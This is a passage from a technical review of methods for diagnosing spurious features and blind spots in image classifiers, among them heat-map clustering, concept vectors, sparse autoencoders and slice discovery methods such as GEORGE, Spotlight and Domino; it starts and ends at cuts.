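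The same question applies to the missing relationships on SUN. The one with the largest divergence, 1.05, was an expected negative relationship between foliage and "man-made". Zhang and colleagues explain that man-made things and vegetation appear together in many of the training images. They call this a typical dataset bias and recommend adding images with only one of the two. But a tree-lined street has both, and a network that will be used on streets should probably not treat leaves as evidence against buildings, so the expected relationship may be wrong.

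Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defining the correct relationships is an open problem, and they discuss indirect relationships. Neckties and moustaches are both more common on men, but they are different things in different places. A developer can label the pair "not related" to find out whether the network uses moustaches to detect neckties, label it "positive" if that is acceptable, or leave it out if unsure. This approach is sensible, but it turns the labels into decisions about which evidence the network may use, so two developers could reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

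They also argue that a few labelling mistakes do little harm, because each attribute's score averages over many pairs. On CelebA, an attribute has about 30 labelled pairs on average, so one wrong label has a weight of about one thirtieth in the attribute's score. The argument doesn't apply to missing relationships and failure modes, since each depends on the label of one pair. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that labellers repeat, such as those caused by a shared belief about what makes people attractive.

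### Whether the weights show what the network uses

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. Zhang and colleagues accept that the weighted sum holds only near a particular image, but argue that small changes to the image will rarely alter it much. Masking a mouth is a large change, however, and the weights can be misleading about its effect. Suppose a network's smiling score is 1 if either the mouth or the cheeks show a smile. On a broadly smiling face, slightly changing either one doesn't affect the score, because the other is enough. Both gradients are therefore 0, yet the score would fall sharply if both the mouth and the cheeks were masked.

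A weight can also be large for an activation that contains no information about the attribute. Erogullari and colleagues warn that this tends to happen with linear classifiers, whose weights researchers often use to locate an attribute inside a network. For example, one activation might respond to smiles and shadows and another to shadows alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the smile, which gives weights of $(1, -1)$. If another attribute, such as bags under the eyes, uses only the shadow activation, its weights are $(0, 1)$ and the cosine between the two weight vectors is about $-0.71$. The method would find a strong negative relationship between the attributes, although the negative weight for smiles only corrects for shadows.

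Erogullari and colleagues also adjusted their 40 directions until they were nearly at right angles. The adjusted directions separated images with an attribute from images without it almost as well as the originals. A high cosine between two of the original directions therefore doesn't mean that the network can't distinguish the attributes. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, because their weights come from the network's own outputs and can't be rotated freely.

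Overlap between attribute directions can still cause unwanted changes. When Erogullari and colleagues moved a face along the original "necktie" direction in an image-generating model, the model added a moustache and glasses as well as the tie. With the adjusted direction, it added the tie with much less effect on the rest of the face. They show this on only a few example images, and the model generates faces rather than classifying them.

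Zhang and colleagues used the first convolutional layer because its higher-resolution feature maps can locate a pattern more precisely. They argue that, although first-layer filters mostly match edges, the edges of black hair and those of a smile should be in different places. The cosine then depends largely on location, which may work well for hair and mouths, but attributes in the same place are harder to separate. Lipstick, a smile and an open mouth all involve edges around the lips, so a network could have good representations of them that overlap. The reverse problem arises with fur colour and species, where the spurious feature covers the same part of the image as the animal.

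Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*, recommend looking for bias in the final layers of a network. They trained CNNs to classify gender on 18,000 faces, 90% of them from one ethnic group, and measured the strongest average activation in each layer. In an example from one network, the early layers responded strongly to every group, but activations for the under-represented groups fell sharply towards the final layers. This bias concerns how strongly a network responds to different people, whereas Zhang and colleagues examine whether two attributes share features. Bias in later layers can still affect Zhang and colleagues' method, because its weights are propagated back from the score through those layers. Running the method at several layers would show how much the choice of layer matters, but Zhang and colleagues report diagnoses from the first layer only.

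### Later work

No one seems to have published an attempt to reproduce these experiments or to run the method on a newer network. In 2025, Erogullari and colleagues compared the same 40 attributes by cosine similarity, but they did not cite the paper or use human rules about which attributes should be related.

Other researchers used a different method and also found that the bias in a representation need not match the bias in the data. *Attention IoU* (2025) examines classifiers trained on CelebA using attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. A classifier's representation of "male" influenced other attributes unevenly, and some attributes had biases that simple correlations between the labels didn't explain.

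Later work has also tried to find flaws without test images, while depending less on a fixed list of attributes. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask the user for written prompts that name attributes relevant to the task. Their system uses an image generator and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to search for altered images that reverse the classifier's prediction. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the network to have an output for each attribute, but the user still has to think of the attribute. If the generator changes only the intended attribute, the prediction on an altered image is also more direct evidence of what the network depends on than a cosine between weights.

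Zhang and colleagues hoped to build the rules into training so that a network would learn better representations from the start. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* describes a related approach for categories that often occur together. One of its two methods trains the network to reduce the overlap between the image regions it uses for each category. Both methods did much better than strong baselines on images where a category appeared outside its usual context, the images a failure mode is meant to predict.

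## Finding spurious features in activations and heat maps, 2018 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues' method could check only the attributes that a network estimated, and people had to specify beforehand how those attributes should relate. Most later methods have neither limitation. An algorithm picks out a few features or groups of images that matter to the network, and a person decides whether each one is part of the object. This is easier than writing rules. Few people would think to ask whether a network relies on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, but anyone who sees the feeder highlighted can tell that it isn't part of the bird.

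### Testing a concept that someone already suspects

Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, don't require the network to have an output for the concept, but someone still has to think of the concept.

Suppose a developer suspects that a network's "dog" score depends on black fur. The developer collects photographs of black fur and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ points from the random photographs towards black fur, at right angles to the classifier's boundary. For each photograph $x$ of a dog, the method then calculates

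$$S(x) = \nabla h(g(x)) \cdot v$$

where $g(x)$ lists the activations in that layer and $h$ turns them into the dog score. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small step towards black fur would raise the score. The test reports the share of dog photographs for which this is true. Kim and colleagues repeat the test with different random photographs, because even a meaningless direction can give a high share by chance.

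This method can test for a bias that a developer already suspects, but it can't discover others, because a developer who has never thought of bird feeders won't collect photographs of them. The vector also comes from a linear classifier, so Erogullari and colleagues' warning about such vectors applies. If the photographs of black fur are darker overall than the random ones, the vector will partly represent darkness.

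### Grouping heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, start without a list of concepts. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, sorts a classifier's predictions by which parts of the image they depended on. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
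3. Cluster the heat maps.
4. Show the clusters to a person, starting with the classes whose clusters are most clearly separated.

The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a class back through the network until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation:

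$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

To cluster the heat maps, SpRAy links each one to those most similar to it. It records the links in a matrix $W$ and the number of links per map in a diagonal matrix $D$, then computes the eigenvalues of $D - W$ (the experiments use a normalised version). The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real heat maps rarely separate completely, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

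They applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. The heat maps for "horse" formed four clusters. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the remaining two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, which came from an online collection of horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after the researchers removed the tag from its photograph, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they pasted the tag onto the image.

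This classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a CNN. It summarises local edge patterns in a long list of numbers and gives them to a linear support vector machine. Lapuschkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a CNN on PASCAL photographs, and removing the tag hardly changed its score. The two models had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.5 and 81.6, so nobody could have told from that figure that one of them relied on the tag. The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual heat maps, so the horse result confirms that the clustering can recover a known problem.

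SpRAy's new discovery did concern the CNN. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the borders by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph. For aeroplanes, this mostly added blue sky. One cluster of aeroplane heat maps highlighted the top and bottom borders, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They then filled the borders in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score. These results are good evidence that the borders affected the output, although the network did not depend mainly on them to recognise aeroplanes.

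The source tag and the borders were each always in the same place, which suits a method that compares small heat maps position by position. A bird feeder can appear anywhere in a photograph, so heat maps that highlight it might not form a cluster. A heat map also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For a black dog, it could cover the body whether the network relied on the coat's colour or the body's shape.

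*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) instead clusters a CNN's embeddings and uses heat maps only to interpret the clusters. It keeps only the clusters on which accuracy is less than two thirds of overall accuracy, so a person has fewer to inspect. But this means the method can find a spurious feature only if the feature causes errors on the test set. It would have missed the source tag, because the tag helped the classifier recognise horses in the test set.

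### Asking people whether a feature is part of the object

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ask people about individual numbers in the embedding, which they call neural features. They worked with ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training photographs in each. The embedding of their CNN, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 numbers, far too many to inspect for every class. They rank the features for class $i$ by

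$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \cdot w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average value of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight of that feature in the class score. The product is the average amount that the feature adds to the score. This ranking deliberately ignores errors, because a network could classify every image correctly by means of a spurious feature.

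The features of an ordinary CNN are often hard for people to interpret, so Singla and Feizi took theirs from an adversarially robust network, which is trained on images altered slightly to fool it. For each of the top five features in a class, five Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. They also saw a definition of the class and three examples. They then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background. Workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour.

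Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, chosen mainly because networks did especially well or badly on them. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features (five per class) as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so inspecting more features per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

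The researchers applied each judgement about a feature to the 65 images of the class that activated it most. For each of the 160 spurious features, they asked new workers to compare the top five of these images with the bottom five. In 152 cases, most workers said that the heat maps highlighted the same thing. The resulting set has 52,521 images with masks that mark core and spurious regions, and no one drew the masks by hand.

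Singla and Feizi first told workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final wording, workers decide whether the feature is part of the object. This solves the problem with limbs but creates another in the white dog example. Black fur is part of a black dog, so workers would mark it as core even if the network used only its colour. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach might similarly miss signals such as gender or race, which have no particular location in the image.

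### How much the spurious regions affect accuracy

Singla and Feizi tested whether ordinary CNNs also depended on the spurious regions by adding random noise to those regions and measuring the fall in accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on a core region, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region caused a drop at least 20% higher than noise on some core region.

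The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison needs only one spurious feature and one core feature per class, so a class could qualify even if its other core features mattered far more. Across all the classes, four ordinary CNNs lost similar amounts of accuracy from noise on core regions and noise on spurious ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. But noise can also cause errors by adding a pattern of its own, and the masks have soft edges, so noise meant for the water may reach the duck. The drake result is harder to explain this way because noise had such different effects on the two kinds of region.

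In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that such tests do not show whether a feature is harmful, meaning that the feature alone is enough to produce the class label. They looked for photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four ImageNet models assigned the label "hummingbird" to photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird present, including photographs of bees on a feeder. Confident errors of this kind are unknown unknowns. Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds are a candidate blind spot because feeders appear in ImageNet's training set only with hummingbirds.

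Real photographs are more convincing than added noise because they resemble the images a network might receive in use. But they don't give an error rate for bird feeders in general. Neuhaus and colleagues found the photographs using the same features they were testing, so the collection probably favours feeders to which the networks respond strongly.

### Splitting a class score into components

To find the features, Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. For class $k$, they multiply each number in the embedding $\phi(x)$ by its weight in the class score:

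$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The class score is the sum of these products plus a constant. They then find the principal components $v_l$ of $\psi_k$ over the training images of that class. The distance of an image from the class average $\bar{\psi}_k$ in the direction of component $l$ is

$$d_l(x) = v_l^\top \left(\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k\right)$$

The component's contribution to the class score is this distance multiplied by $s_l$, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, so $\alpha_l(x) = s_l \, d_l(x)$. The contributions of all components plus a constant add up exactly to the score.

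This still leaves too many components to inspect. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the method starts from a plain grey image and makes a small change that maximises that component. It keeps the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If a generated image mainly shows a feeder and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feature is likely to be harmful. This step needs an adversarially robust network, because the same procedure on an ordinary one produces meaningless noise.

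A person then sees the ten generated images, each with the five training images that score highest on its component and their heat maps. One machine learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes, at about 45 seconds each, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed 15.

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 |
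| Features shown per class | 5 | 10 |
| People who judged them | Crowd workers, five per feature | One researcher, then a second as a check |
| Reported cost | $0.10 per task | About 13 hours for the first pass |
| Features marked as spurious | 160 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 233 |

The two teams chose their classes differently, and Neuhaus and colleagues applied a stricter test, so the counts don't show which method finds more of the existing spurious features.

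Singla and Feizi's ranking and principal component analysis also favour different features. Suppose a feeder adds 4 points to the hummingbird score in 15% of the training photographs and nothing in the rest, while another feature adds 1 point in every photograph. Singla and Feizi's ranking uses the averages, 0.6 and 1, so it puts the constant feature first. Principal component analysis depends on variation, so it would pick up the feeder and miss the constant feature. If every dog in the training set is black, fur colour resembles the constant feature, and the components might not isolate it. Singla and Feizi's ranking could select it, but their workers would call it part of the dog.

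Once someone has identified the spurious components, a correction called SpuFix removes their positive contributions from the score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for the class. If a photograph has a hummingbird score of 12, of which the feeder contributes 5, the corrected score is 7. The correction requires no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another network, the method finds the direction in that network's embedding that varies most closely with the original component over the training images of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found the components in a CNN, but they report that the correction also works on vision transformers. It reduced dependence on the spurious features with a negligible effect on test accuracy. A small effect is what one would expect if the test set contains few images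 of feeders without hummingbirds, so test accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit.

### Naming filters automatically

Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, automate the work of identifying what each filter in a CNN shows, which a person would otherwise have to do. Their method, LaViSE, learns to translate the network's activations into words, using a reference collection of images with named objects. To name a filter, it takes the images that activate the filter most, gives more weight to other filters that are active in the same places, and returns the words that come up most often. Because it places words with related meanings near each other in a shared space, it can suggest names that are not among the labels in the reference collection.

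Human raters accepted the first word LaViSE gave for 74% of the filters in one CNN, compared with 70% for NetDissect, an earlier method limited to a fixed list of concepts. A harder test used reference images from a different collection, which is closer to how a developer would use the method. Acceptance fell to 46% for LaViSE and 24% for NetDissect.

Yang and colleagues also used the filter names to look for dataset bias. They trained a CNN to classify the gender of people in MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and compared how often each filter was strongly active on photographs of men and of women. Filters named "white" and "food" showed large differences, although neither word is a category in MS COCO. For concepts that matched a category, the differences agreed closely with those in the human labels. The analysis needs gender labels but no labels for food or clothing. A difference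 in activation shows that a pattern exists in the photographs, but showing that the network uses it would take a further test, such as switching off the filter.

### The objection to heat maps

Heat maps can look convincing even when they reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This should change any heat map that reflects what the network has learned, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Both methods tend to highlight edges, which outline the object and so look plausible to a person whatever the network has learned. Simple gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which Krishnakumar and colleagues and Neuhaus and colleagues use. In a second test, some methods produced similar heat maps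 for networks trained normally and networks trained on randomly assigned labels.

A heat map method can pass these tests and still fail to reveal a spurious feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then tested heat maps, concept activation methods and methods that rank training images by their influence on a prediction. None was effective if the user didn't know which artefact to look for, and a blurred background was especially difficult to detect. Heat maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it didn't.

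This matters for Singla and Feizi's method because its workers relied heavily on heat maps. When they explained their answers, they used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the label for the altered images, only 29 times. The randomisation test is less of a problem for these heat maps because they are feature maps enlarged to the size of the image and depend directly on the network's weights. The 2022 objection still applies to features without a clear location.

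Neuhaus and colleagues argue that heat maps work better on adversarially robust networks, whose gradients are more informative, and they require the generated image and the training images to point to the same feature. Yang and colleagues ran their own version of the randomisation test by applying LaViSE to a CNN with random weights. The share of correct concepts among LaViSE's top five words fell from 22.6% to 0.9%, so the words depend on what the network has learned.

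The best reply is to use the heat map to identify suspect features and then test each one by changing the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they replaced the borders of the aeroplane photographs, an artefact they hadn't known about until they saw the clusters. Such tests can rule out false alarms, but they can't show how many spurious features the search missed, because researchers test only the features they noticed in the heat maps. A search that uses a robust network may also miss features that only an ordinary network relies on.

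### Sparse autoencoders

Methods that inspect an embedding one number at a time also have trouble when a single number responds to several unrelated things, such as feeders and red flowers. Researchers call this polysemanticity. One explanation is that the network represents more features than the embedding has numbers, so some numbers respond to more than one feature. Principal components don't fully solve this, because an embedding can't have more principal components than numbers.

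A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f_{\text{enc}}(x)\|_1\right]$$

The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activations $x$ into the longer list, and the decoder $f_{\text{dec}}$ approximately reconstructs $x$ from that list. The first term penalises errors in this reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in the list, which pushes most entries to zero. Ideally, feeders and red flowers end up in separate entries, and a person can inspect each entry by looking at the images that activate it.

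Researchers developed sparse autoencoders as an interpretability tool mainly on language models and have since applied them to image models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. A user selects a patch of an image, and the autoencoder finds other images with the same feature. The paper treats the result as a hypothesis about the model that still needs testing, which is also the sensible way to treat a heat map.

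In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of a ConvNeXt, a recent CNN design, that classified aircraft types. Several of the autoencoder's entries corresponded to recognisable aircraft parts. Sharma then blurred the relevant image patches and, separately, suppressed the entries, and measured how the class scores and confidence changed. Some entries still responded to more than one thing, and the entries located features only roughly.

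Sharma's experiment tests whether the entries are interpretable and relevant to the class, not whether the method can find a spurious feature. The same procedure could be used to find one. If an entry responded to runways or sky and suppressing it lowered the score for one type of aircraft, the network would be relying on the background. A stronger test would be to plant a spurious feature in the training photographs and ask people who didn't know about it to find it among the entries, as in the 2022 experiments on heat maps.

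Even an autoencoder with clear entries may leave out a feature that the network uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features. Image models may behave differently, but if they don't, finding no spurious feature in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network has none.

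## Grouping a network's errors into subgroups, 2020 to 2024

Singla and Feizi ranked features without looking at errors, but other researchers start from the errors. They assume the developer has an evaluation set with class labels and can easily see which dogs the network labelled "cat". The set has no labels for fur colour, breed or background, so the developer can't tell whether those dogs have anything in common.

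A slice discovery method searches for the common property automatically. It takes a trained network and a labelled evaluation set and returns a few slices, which are sets of images that may be blind spots. Like any blind spot, a good slice needs both a high error rate and a common property. Images of dogs on grass have a common property, but they aren't a blind spot if the network classifies most of them correctly.

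### Clustering each class

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already shown that clusters in a network's embedding can separate X-rays with chest drains from those without. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues turned this into an automatic method, GEORGE, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020). For each class, GEORGE reduces the dimensions of the image embeddings and clusters them. Clusters on which the network has low accuracy are candidate blind spots.

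Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the subgroups on which a network fails are often rare. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters automatically, splits the data further to look for small clusters it missed, and discards splits that seem spurious.

If a network is less accurate on white dogs than on black ones, the two groups must have different distributions of embeddings, even if the network never received labels for fur colour. This is because the network's prediction depends only on the embedding, so identical distributions would give equal accuracy. Suppose the network recognises 97.5% of black dogs and 25% of white ones. Given equal numbers of each, guessing "white" for every dog that the network mislabels and "black" for the rest would be right 86% of the time. The best possible rule based on the embedding must do at least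 as well.

This argument guarantees some separation but not a cluster. The white dogs could lie at one end of a continuous spread, with no gap for a clustering algorithm to find.

A network can also separate subgroups when the difference has no effect on its output. A class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so two groups of images can be far apart in the embedding and still get the same score. Training the network to give the right score therefore doesn't have to bring them together. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the others. In 60% of their runs, GEORGE split the sevens into two clusters with different styles of handwriting.

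They then checked whether the clusters matched subgroups that people had already labelled. In the table, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that is in the cluster. The best cluster reached at least the values shown in 80% of runs for the eights and in every run for the others.

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
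|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten eights, mostly removed from training | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, using a general-purpose embedding | 6% | 93% | 68% |

The low precision would make a cluster hard to name. Of every 100 blond people, six are men, and the cluster contains about five of those men along with 32 women. A person looking through it would probably not conclude that the network fails on men.

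The clusters are more useful as a warning that a network does badly on some subgroup. The network that recognised blond hair was 95.7% accurate overall but only 40.3% accurate on blond men. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, much closer to the figure for blond men. Part of such a drop can be due to chance, since the worst of many clusters will usually fall below the average. Sohoni and colleagues found that dividing the data into too many clusters gave estimates that were too pessimistic.

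The most useful finding came from the skin lesions. The network had an AUC of 0.957, but about half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also divided the benign lesions without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The AUC for biopsied lesions was only 0.875, so a clinic that relied on the overall AUC would overestimate how well the network does on the cases that doctors also found hard.

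### What a network gets wrong early in training

GEORGE groups images by where they lie in a trained network's embedding. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) instead use the order in which a network learns features. They assume that a network relies on a spurious feature only if it is easier to learn than the intended one, and that the network learns the easier feature first. The images it misclassifies early in training should then be those that contradict the bias.

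They tested the premise on handwritten digits. In 99% of the training images, each digit appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit was only 50.3% accurate on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the network instead had to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as with unbiased data.

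The losses followed the same pattern. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the network assigns low confidence to the correct label. When the network had to name the digit, its loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero, while its loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall.

Nam and colleagues train a biased network to make the exceptions stand out more. They change its loss so that an image's influence on training is multiplied by $p^q$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$, an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its influence, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies correctly, which makes it depend even more on the easy feature.

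They train a second network at the same time, which is meant to avoid the bias. Each training image gets the score

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is its loss in the biased network and $\ell_D$ its loss in the second one. A white dog with losses of 3.0 and 0.5 scores 0.86. A black dog with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.25. A high score marks an image as a likely exception, and the second network gives it more weight in training.

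In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure. They train one network in the ordinary way, with regularisation to limit memorisation, and select the training images the network gets wrong. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes the selected images as the inferred minority group. The training set needs no subgroup labels, though a developer may have some for a much smaller validation set.

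The premise failed when Nam and colleagues reversed their task so that the network had to name the colour. Its losses on ordinary images and exceptions were almost the same, so early errors would not have revealed the exceptions. This did little harm because the network barely used the spurious feature. It would be worse if a network learned the intended feature first and a spurious one later. For example, it might learn to recognise most horses by their shape, then use a source tag to classify the difficult photographs. Its early errors would be the difficult photographs, whether or not they had a tag.

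Early errors also include images that are hard for unrelated reasons. Nam and colleagues point out that networks are slow to learn randomly labelled images too, so a mislabelled cat could end up in the same set as a white dog. These methods also need at least a few exceptions in the training data, because if every dog in the training set is black, no white dog can appear among the early errors. In *Learning from Failure*, exceptions made up 0.5% of the most biased training sets.

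### Why the data can't say which feature is spurious

Suppose each digit in the training set always appeared in its own colour. A dataset labelled by digit would be identical to one labelled by colour. An algorithm that received only the images and labels would have to return the same answer for both, so if it identified colour as the spurious feature, it would be right for the dataset labelled by digit but wrong for the one labelled by colour.

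If the labels always followed the digit, a few exceptions would be enough to settle the question, but real labels rarely follow one feature exactly. Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "dog", of which 81 show both a long muzzle and dark fur, nine show only the muzzle, nine show only the fur and one shows neither. If the photographs labelled "cat" show the reverse pattern, each feature agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs. Swapping the names of the two features would leave every count unchanged, so the counts can't show what people already know, that a white dog is still a dog.

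Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that an algorithm can't reliably identify the features that stay valid across different sets of conditions, which they call environments, unless it has further information about those environments. Suppose we knew which website each photograph came from. If muzzles agreed with the label 90% of the time on every website, while fur agreed 99% of the time on one and 60% on another, fur would probably be the spurious feature.

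Their method uses this extra information to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division in which a single classifier performs worst relative to classifiers fitted separately to each environment, because that division reveals an unstable feature. Lin and colleagues also give conditions on the extra information and show that, in a fairly general setting, these are necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

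The early-error methods avoid the problem by assuming that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. Nam and colleagues' reversed task shows that this assumption can be wrong, because colour was the easier feature in both tasks but spurious in only one.

This limits only what an algorithm can conclude about the cause of a blind spot. A developer can still find the blind spot, because class labels are enough to show that the network fails on white dogs.

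### Searching for a region of high loss

GEORGE divides up the whole embedding, including the parts where the network does well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search only for a region where the average loss is high. Their method places a "spotlight" with centre $\mu$ in the embedding and gives each image a weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \|x_i - \mu\|^2,\; 0\right)$$

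where $x_i$ is the image's embedding and $\tau$ controls how narrow the spotlight is. An image at the centre has a weight of 1, and images beyond a certain distance have a weight of 0. The method then looks for the $\mu$ and $\tau$ that maximise the weighted average loss

$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\, \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \geq S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the best spotlight would shrink to the single image with the highest loss, which might just be mislabelled. But a large $S$ can hide a small blind spot. In an evaluation set of 10,000 images, a minimum size of 2% is a total weight of 200. Suppose a blind spot has 50 images with an average loss of 3, and its neighbours have a loss of 0.1. If every weight is 1, a spotlight on the blind spot must also include 150 neighbours, which lowers its average loss to about 0.83. The method would then choose a region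 of 200 images with an average loss of 1 over the blind spot. Lowering the minimum to 50 would let it choose the blind spot instead.

d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10%. Small spotlights contained too few images for them to see a theme, and large ones included too much. They settled on 2% for images. To find further spotlights, the method lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

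Researchers ran the spotlight method on a ResNet-18 that predicted the perceived gender of faces. The first five spotlights mostly showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. The method used no labels for age, race, pose or lighting. GEORGE found six clusters in the same network, and the three with the highest loss mixed different camera angles, lighting conditions and obstructions.

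On ImageNet, the spotlights contained people at work, tools, green plants, food with people posing, and dogs. Each theme is easy to see, but it covers many similar classes that the network confuses with one another. From the dog spotlight, a developer learns that the network has trouble with dogs, which is unsurprising in a dataset with many breeds. GEORGE couldn't have returned that spotlight because it clusters each class separately. Its algorithm also failed when run on the 50 validation images in each ImageNet class.

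The evidence for the spotlights comes from people judging whether the images had something in common. This gives no estimate of how many blind spots the method missed. D'Eon and colleagues also report that the results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

### Weighing errors against similarity

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) combines parts of both approaches. It divides the whole embedding, as GEORGE does, but takes errors into account while forming the slices. It also replaces the network's embedding with one from a model trained on images and text together, usually CLIP for ordinary photographs. CLIP places a photograph of a white dog close to the words "a white dog". Domino needs only the network's predictions, so a developer can use it without access to the network's internals.

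Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. The method adjusts these distributions to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^\gamma\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^\gamma$$

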